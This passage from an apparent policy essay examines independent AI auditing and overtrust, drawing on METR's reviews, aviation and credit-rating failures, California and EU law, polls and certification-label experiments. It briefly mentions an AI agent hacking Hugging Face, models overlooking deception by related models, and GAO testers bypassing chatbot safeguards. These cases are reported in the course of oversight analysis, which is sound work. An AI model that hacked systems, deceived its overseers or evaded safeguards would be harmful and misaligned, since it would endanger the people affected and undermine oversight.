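Evaluators have also accepted less than they asked for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before OpenAI announced its agreement with Transluce. Apollo argued in September for employee-equivalent access and in November took on a restricted-access pilot, which it called an ambitious first step. They may well have been right to accept, since refusing would have left the public knowing even less. But their decisions suggest that evaluators have little bargaining power when the company can invite someone else. An evaluator's agreement to take part is therefore weak evidence that it considers the terms adequate.

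Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. This may be true, because a promise to work with an independent auditor is much easier to keep than a promise to treat one like an employee.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 shows how access and AI tools can both limit a single inquiry. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the incident. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, they at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

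The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. At a minute per document, three people working eight hours a day for six days could read 8,640 documents. They wrote that the volume of material meant they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. He also said there were no good methods yet for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together, which was the subject of the investigation.

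If an AI agent claims that a log contains a certain message, a human can open the log and check, but if the agent fails to mention a message, the human has nothing to check. The investigators' reports of what the agents in the incident did are therefore more reliable than any conclusion that the investigators found no sign of something, provided a person checked the originals.

Auditors can measure what AI agents miss, but it takes work. Suppose the agents search a million records and flag 200 as relevant. People can read those 200 and discard the false alarms, but to learn what the agents missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 and found nothing relevant, up to 1% of the unflagged records, or nearly 10,000, could still be relevant under the 3/n rule. A sample of that size would also almost always miss a single decisive message.

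Asking a second AI model to check the first helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine language models did. If an auditor analyses a company's records with that company's own model, a model that overlooks a certain kind of deception in its own behaviour might also overlook it in the records of a closely related model. METR's use of donated tokens makes this problem possible, but does not show that it occurred in any particular investigation.

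It was still reasonable for the investigators to use AI. Most of the material would otherwise have gone unread, and even a poor search can find things. They were also candid about the method, so readers can allow for its weakness. Later reports could mislead readers if they describe the same method as a review of all the records, because readers will assume that people did the reading.

### Seeing how far a finding rests on the company's word

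Readers can allow for an auditor's dependence only if the auditor discloses it. METR did this well in its November study of Anthropic, despite poor conditions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the work of the separate embedded team, but METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

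METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also warns, in a summary translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz reports that the study nevertheless moved many people towards expecting faster AI progress. Some change was reasonable, because METR is competent and had unusually good access. But someone who had read the warning should have changed their mind less than if METR had published the evidence.

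McCandlish's agreement adds only a little, since he and METR were looking at the same data. It is also not obviously an admission against Anthropic's interest, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster development might please investors even if it alarmed regulators.

Auditors can disclose where their conclusions depend on non-public evidence. METR tries to indicate every such place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate, and says so, which means readers should not take its silence about the omissions as approval. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted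 and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could compare the public version with the full text.

Readers of an audit report would benefit most from knowing where each important fact came from. An auditor who reports that a company monitors all internal use of its models, for example, might have tried to use a model without triggering the monitors, read logs that the company selected, heard it from an engineer, or accepted an attestation. The auditor could write the same sentence in each case, although testing the monitors gives direct evidence about the places tested and an attestation rests entirely on the company's word. Readers also need to know what the auditor asked for and did not get. They need to know how much of the material only an AI system read, because otherwise they cannot tell a careful reading from an automated search.

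The company usually knows best which details would help a rival or an attacker, but it also has the most to gain from defining confidentiality broadly. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when disclosure might enable harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any material disagreement. The reviewer would also need to be independent of the company.

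## Regulators' reliance on outside assurance

Suppose a state official has 30 days to decide whether to act against a new AI model. Nobody in her four-person office can run the tests, so she relies on an auditor's report that found no serious flaw. One of the four, an engineer, can at least read the technical appendix and notice if the auditor skipped something. The next year the engineer leaves for a better-paid job. When another report arrives with the same conclusion, the official relies on it just as much, although nobody left in her office can tell a thorough audit from a careless one.

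An official with little time and no access to a model may do much better by relying on a good auditor than by trying to assess the model herself. Delegation becomes overtrust when she can no longer judge the auditor's work but relies on it as if she could. The law can also produce overtrust by entitling every certified company to sell its product. The official then has no decision left to make, and a bad certificate does harm even if no one believes it.

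Regulators delegate partly because doing the audits themselves would be expensive. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough first estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Expertise is also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. According to the report's credits, one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

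### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. By then about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to check Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these employees, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

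In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of how the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Early in the project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's staff. By November 2016, a few months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety assessments of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was pointing too steeply upwards.

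In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the tail stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. It did not send the FAA revised certification documents. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials deciding how much training pilots needed did not. The FAA's file still described a much weaker system than the one that flew, so it would have falsely reassured even an engineer who read it carefully.

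Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

Boeing had also seen signs of the danger years earlier. The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator once took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the agency did not. In a 2016 company survey cited in the same report, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

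Delegation doesn't fully explain the crashes. FAA engineers might have accepted the design even if they had done all the work themselves, because designers commonly assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within a few seconds. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether the Boeing certification work it relied on was adequate.

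The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf. It also prohibits interference with those employees and restricts delegation of work on critical systems until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond to those systems. These changes address what the FAA had failed to learn, but they work only if the agency has staff who can understand what manufacturers disclose.

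In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was faulty manufacturing. The 2020 reforms did not mainly address manufacturing, but the FAA's head said it was time to re-examine delegation.

### Credit ratings as legal requirements

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors were once free to ignore it. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds that had high ratings from agencies it recognised. Other regulators wrote ratings into their rules for banks, insurers and money market funds.

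Under an American rule adopted in 2001, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held. For $100 of mortgage-backed securities with one of the two highest ratings, it needed $1.60. A banker could therefore have a good reason to rely on an AAA rating he privately thought was worthless, because buying the securities instead of the loans reduced the capital his bank needed by $2.40 per $100.

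Financial regulators had little ability to judge the credit ratings their rules depended on. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to inspect the rating agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of the ratings or the methods used to produce them.

Since the 1970s the largest rating agencies had also charged bond issuers instead of the investors who used the ratings. An issuer that disliked the likely rating could take a mortgage security to another agency, and a few large banks brought much of the business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

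Issuer payment was only part of the problem with mortgage-security ratings, because companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, which were much more reliable. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, and the agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Ratings were least reliable where the securities had a short record and a few powerful customers provided much of the agencies' income. Auditors of frontier AI are in a similar position on both counts.

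The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. It also created an office within the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products, instead of letting issuers choose them. The final law sent that idea to the SEC for study, and issuers still generally choose.

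The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles in 2010 for ending "mechanistic" reliance on credit ratings. It wanted regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules where possible, and banks and investors to develop their own ability to judge credit. By 2014 it had found uneven progress across countries and parts of the financial system. Removing a rating from a rule is fairly easy, but someone still has to decide how risky the bond is, and a small bank may have nobody who can. American bank regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities with a formula based on the underlying loans and how the security shares out losses. This avoids relying on agencies that compete for clients, but the formula can leave out risks that a good analyst would notice.

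### What a pass brings under California law

Because of this history, we should ask who verifies a developer's claims under any AI law, who checks the verifier, and what legal benefit comes from passing. California has the most detailed American rules on AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations, which California's Government Operations Agency will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether it qualifies. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The law does not stop the company from choosing a different verifier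 the next year.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation and conduct that raises doubts about a verifier's competence. These grounds are sensible, but a careless auditor can have good documentation and no conflicts of interest. Each verifier must also send the agency a yearly report summarising its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require verifiers to include how often they missed a serious flaw, and the agency would find this hard to measure without retesting some of the models.

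SB 813 limits the legal benefit of an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 813 also states that the agency's criteria are not a state endorsement of any system.

An early draft of the bill offered developers much more than the final version. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the draft gave a developer with a certified model a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, probably without the developer's records or an expert who had tested the model. Under the final wording, a plaintiff can argue, for example, that the audit lasted four days or covered a different danger, and the court can give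 it little weight. An audit's legal value can therefore match its quality more easily. Lawmakers were right to drop the presumption, even though it would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer for audits.

AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less proof of skill. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law will have to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, so investigators can re-examine a faulty one.

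Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements for these audits. The number will help customers look up an auditor, but they could easily mistake it for proof that the state has tested the auditor's work. Registration mainly requires auditors to supply information about their services, certifications and procedures.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but CBS News reported the signing under the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A reader who saw only the headline might reasonably conclude that an AI company operating in California must have passed an audit or assessment.

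Newsom issued an executive order nine days after signing the laws to bring some of the work forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027. So as of December 2026, California has a law about verifiers but hasn't published the criteria for choosing them.

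### Illinois, the European Union and the White House

California's earlier law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents to the state. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, follows a similar approach. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the California, Illinois and New York laws as together creating a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and critical incidents. Incident reports give regulators evidence that has not passed through an auditor, although it still comes from the company. If a developer has excellent audits but reports many incidents, officials should question the audits.

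Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European ("harmonised") standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. When the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, many developers will be able to assess their own systems without an outside auditor. For some biometric systems, they will need a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority designates and monitors. The developer will generally choose and pay the notified body.

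This is closer to the old credit-rating rules than anything in SB 813 is, because a finding can change how the law treats a product. But the presumption covers only what the standard covers, and European authorities can act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. That power is a good safeguard in principle, but an authority with no engineers would seldom know when to use it.

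Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their obligations. Following the code does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity. The code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluation but allows exceptions, including when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This exception is realistic because few evaluators exist, but it lets a developer comply with the code without any outsider having tested its model. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California's agency lacks this power under SB 813 and can examine only the auditor.

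In the White House Accord, signed in September, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Accord has no legal force, so the companies can choose who checks them, no official can use it to reject a weak audit, and passing brings no legal benefit. It might still produce overtrust if legislators took it as a reason not to pass a law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) sets out a federal bill that would also use independent verification organisations, but Congress has not enacted it.

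### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has a law that relies on private AI auditors. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, or gives them high scores, but they don't cover disability or age. They also have no pass mark, so an employer can publish an audit showing large differences between groups and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

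In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13. The other 373 employers, with no published audit, did not necessarily break the law. Employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software, partly because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each of the 373 might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a condition the study calls "null compliance".

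Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected people from a disadvantaged group at more than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. American employment law often uses 0.8 as a rough warning threshold. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers that received bad results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply, and published nothing. In the second case, readers would see only the good results, as they would if a company commissioned three audits and published only the one it passed.

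The city department was poorly placed to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. If each instance involved a different company, about half of the companies had a potential violation, and the department's failure to find a violation was almost no evidence that an employer was obeying the law.

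The comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints. Complaints from job applicants are an unreliable way to find violations in any case, because someone who never gets an interview may not know that software rejected her. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations.

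The failure was in enforcement. The department could not reliably tell which companies were complying, and better auditors would not have fixed that. None of this shows that the private auditors did bad work. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to watch, so a regulator would be less likely to overlook a missing audit. But it would be harder to judge an audit's quality, because a bias audit is mostly arithmetic on hiring records, while a test for dangerous capabilities is not.

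### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on going further. In November the state published an 85-page report prepared with the help of four experts. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed licensed private regulators, an idea that helped to inspire laws of this kind. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

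Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan aims to make auditors' risk assessments accurate rather than just "regulatory theater". According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies could not choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

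Assignment would address that pressure better than SB 813's payment rules do. But the Senate approved the same idea for credit ratings in 2010 and it never took effect, which is a reason to watch what happens to the word "consider".

Two less prominent recommendations might do as much to prevent overtrust. One would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and the other would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Both would give officials ways to learn that an audit had missed something. People inside Boeing knew enough to warn the FAA about MCAS, but the FAA received no such warning.

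Another recommendation is to help fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. This could work slightly against the other recommendations. If the surcharge is a percentage, a developer that buys a longer, more expensive audit will also pay more to the state.

These are only recommendations. Legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants to put full incident reporting and a real shutdown power into law, but his statement did not commit him to having the state choose auditors.

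Making audits compulsory could weaken them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. They could both be right, because companies have less room to choose the cheapest audit available when the law specifies how much access and time the auditor must have, rather than only requiring an audit.

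### Should the state do the testing?

Private auditors may know more than governments. They can pay higher salaries, hire quickly and drop a test that no longer works without waiting for a new rule. Stein and colleagues say public bodies could be the most independent auditors but are inflexible in how they use their resources. An official who replaced METR's tests with worse ones of her own would have more control over the testing but would learn less about whether a model is safe.

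Concentrating the work in the state has other dangers. A government might want to use the hacking ability it is supposed to assess, and keep quiet about what it finds. A president could pressure a public tester to clear a friendly company's model or delay a critic's. The American government's testing centre, once called the AI Safety Institute, has already changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected the centre's capacity and independence. If a single public body tested every model, it would miss the same kinds of problem in all of them, and nobody else would be in a position to notice.

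Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that use some or all of a model's internal workings, which developers are reluctant to show to outsiders. Results from these critical tests might reveal how to make a weapon, and governments already have staff with security clearances who can handle such information. Private auditors could do most of the rest under public oversight, such as reviewing a company's management and security or testing a model only through its inputs and outputs.

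Stein and colleagues base this on nine existing systems of auditing in high-risk industries, including nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Governments tended to be more involved where the potential harm was greater and safety claims were harder to verify. This pattern describes what governments do, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well the systems work. A public body can be formally in charge of an audit and still depend on the company for nearly all its information. Stein and colleagues list aircraft certification as an example of high public involvement, yet the FAA did not understand MCAS.

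The proposal is still persuasive for dangers such as biological weapons, where a private verifier could be careless for years before anything went wrong. A government needs enough skilled people to do the most dangerous tests itself and to recognise poor work in other audits, but it does not have to repeat every audit. Some public bodies are already building or using that ability. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots in under 12 hours of testing each. In November New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise to investigators throughout her office.

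Anyone can test a public chatbot without its developer's permission, but even Britain's AISI usually needs permission to test an unreleased model. California's recommendations would make testing compulsory but leave much of it to licensed auditors. Unless the state also hires people who can test models, it could have the power to revoke licences but be unable to judge which auditors should lose them.

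## What the public infers from safety claims and certification labels

A state official who doubts an auditor can ask for the full report and look for an engineer to read it. Most other people get only a sentence in a news story or a label on a product. Most people in the United States say they don't trust AI companies, although the public might seem the group most likely to overtrust.

Pollsters asked Americans about this repeatedly in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) covers one that Gallup ran with Bentley University. Two more polls followed the hacking incidents of July, one reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by Reuters/Ipsos, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

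| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same survey | Confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 67% had little or none |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had some or a lot |
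| The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, four days to 20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had not so much or none |

The survey questions differ too much to show whether the July incidents reduced trust. Pew's figure for companies was also 59% in 2024, so most Americans lacked confidence in companies well before an AI agent hacked Hugging Face.

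Some of this distrust probably has little to do with AI. In a June poll by Gallup (2026), only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies. Even fewer had that much confidence in newspapers or big business (17% each) or Congress (9%).

Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on party. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of people with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Some of this change may be a fair response to new policies, but few respondents are likely to have compared how well each administration tested models.

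### Wanting independent tests

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of US adults think independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. This is an opinion about who should do the testing, and people who hold it may still doubt every test done so far.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer to measuring trust. In June, 89% of 1,690 US adults supported compulsory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That last answer is surely the right one for most people, and a poll that didn't offer it would have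 recorded many of them as trusting one side or the other.

Support for testing also looks weaker when pollsters include arguments against it. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, gave arguments for and against having government experts test advanced models. It found that 59% supported testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were unsure. Verasight's question about third-party review had no "unsure" answer, which may explain part of the gap between this 59% and Verasight's 89%. The two questions also named different testers.

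In the AIPI survey, 62% wanted the government to set safety standards and check whether companies met them, and 24% preferred to leave this to the companies. Pew found that two-thirds of Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. Voters may still prefer government oversight because they expect companies to do a worse job.

### Confidence outside the United States

Americans' views of AI are not typical of other countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 about their confidence in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 84% in emerging economies. The figure was 46% in New Zealand and over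 90% in Nigeria, India and China. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found distrust of AI almost entirely in English-speaking developed countries.

Nigerians and New Zealanders presumably use many of the same foreign models, and the evidence about their safety is the same in both countries, so it is hard to see how both populations could be well calibrated. But the surveys don't establish which one is wrong. Respondents may also be judging different things, since a company can serve the public interest well in one country and badly in another.

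Most Americans express too little trust in AI companies to be described as overtrusting them, though that description could fit the public in some other countries. How people will react to a particular assurance is also hard to predict from their general attitudes. Someone who distrusts AI companies, for example, may be especially impressed to hear that an outsider has checked one of them.

### Using AI without trusting it

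Many people use AI systems that they say they don't trust. YouGov (2026) found in a February poll that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it little or not at all. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans must be in both groups. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 20% use them for medical advice. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, even though they use it more.

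People's use of AI does not reliably show how much they trust it, so it is not a good reason to dismiss what they tell pollsters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may check the answer with a pharmacist, or may have no doctor to ask. She may also have found from experience that the chatbot answers questions about rashes well, which is a sound reason to use it for them.

Whether people use a model is an even worse guide to what they think about the dangers that frontier audits look for. Suppose a user believes that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If she stops using it, she loses a convenient source of advice and the terrorists still have the model. So her use needn't depend on how safe she thinks the model is for the world. To show that she overtrusts an audit, a researcher would need evidence that it influenced her decision more than its quality justified.

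About two-thirds of employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, which comes closer to showing overtrust in everyday use. Whether they relied on it too much depends on the task, since some output, such as a suggested email greeting, doesn't always need checking. The result also concerns the accuracy of answers, and may not reflect trust in safety audits, which some of these employees may never have heard of.

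### What happens when people see a label

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who said they would be more likely to trust AI systems if organisations had assurance mechanisms rose from 72% to 80%. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped fund the research, although the university team conducted it independently. People also don't always behave as they predict they will.

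Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested this with a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the nonprofit Swiss Digital Initiative. Companies volunteer for an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee of auditing experts reviews the result. There are two audits during the label's three-year term, which is long for AI systems that change every few months.

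A market research agency recruited the survey's 302 participants to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI for each use and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

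| Average rating out of 100 | Before | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. They ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 in Hedges' g, which compares an average change with the variation between people. Effects of this size are usually considered small to medium. The reaction was much larger in some cases, such as hiring, where willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64.

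The design probably exaggerates the effect. Every participant gave both sets of ratings and, between the two sets, answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many must have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The Swiss Digital Initiative also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though Scharowski and colleagues say it had no part in the research.

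The nine-point average rise in trust does not prove that participants were credulous. A trust rating is not a probability, but treating it as one gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose a participant thinks a system has a 49% chance of being sound, then learns that it passed the audit in the earlier example, which catches 60% of flawed systems and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. She should raise her estimate to 68%, an increase of 19 points, which is more than twice the average rise. The participants also did not know how many flaws the Swiss audit would catch, so they could not work out how much their trust should change.

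Better evidence of overtrust is that trust rose for medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters most, even though the label's criteria do not include accuracy. Some increase was reasonable, because patients also care about privacy. But some of the 12 other people the researchers interviewed in depth worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The interviewees also misread the label. Eleven said or implied that "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction".

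### Why another experiment found no general effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

This need not contradict the Swiss result. If a seal raises trust by nine points among the half of participants who trust its issuer and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 4.5 points, which a study could easily miss. The Swiss participants had also read about the label and its criteria before they gave their second ratings, so they had much more reason to think well of it than people who see an unexplained seal from an unfamiliar body.

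People vary a great deal in how much they trust AI, and asking the same people before and after they see a label removes most of that variation. Given the variation in the Swiss data, a before-and-after study would need about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point effect. A study comparing people who saw a label with people who didn't would need about 360, but its participants would have more trouble guessing the researchers' purpose.

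The finding about issuers is partly encouraging. Most people cannot judge an audit, but they may know something about the organisation responsible for it. Relying on reputation is sensible if trustworthy issuers tend to have good reputations. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award labels, 37% wanted a non-governmental organisation to do it, and only 5% chose a company. Reputation is a poor guide when an issuer is famous for something other than good audits, or earned its reputation by doing easier audits.

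### Systems without a label

A label can also affect products that don't carry it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label raised people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. After seeing labeled systems, people trusted unlabeled ones less and were less inclined to use them.

How much a missing label tells people about a product depends on how many developers apply. Scharowski and colleagues point out that when labels are voluntary, a product without one may have failed an audit or may never have had one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 models in the earlier example apply for a label, and 20% of them have the flaw, as in the whole group. The auditor passes 80. Of the 920 models left without a label, 192 are flawed. That is about 21%, barely above the 20% in the whole group, so a missing label is almost no evidence of a flaw.

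If all 1,000 apply, 200 fail to get the label and 120 of those (60%) are flawed, so a missing label is now a serious warning. A buyer who doesn't know how many developers applied can't tell these situations apart. If she avoids unlabelled products when few developers have applied, she may reject a small company's good system only because the company couldn't afford an audit. In that case, the label would have caused undue distrust.

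### Shoppers who ignored web seals

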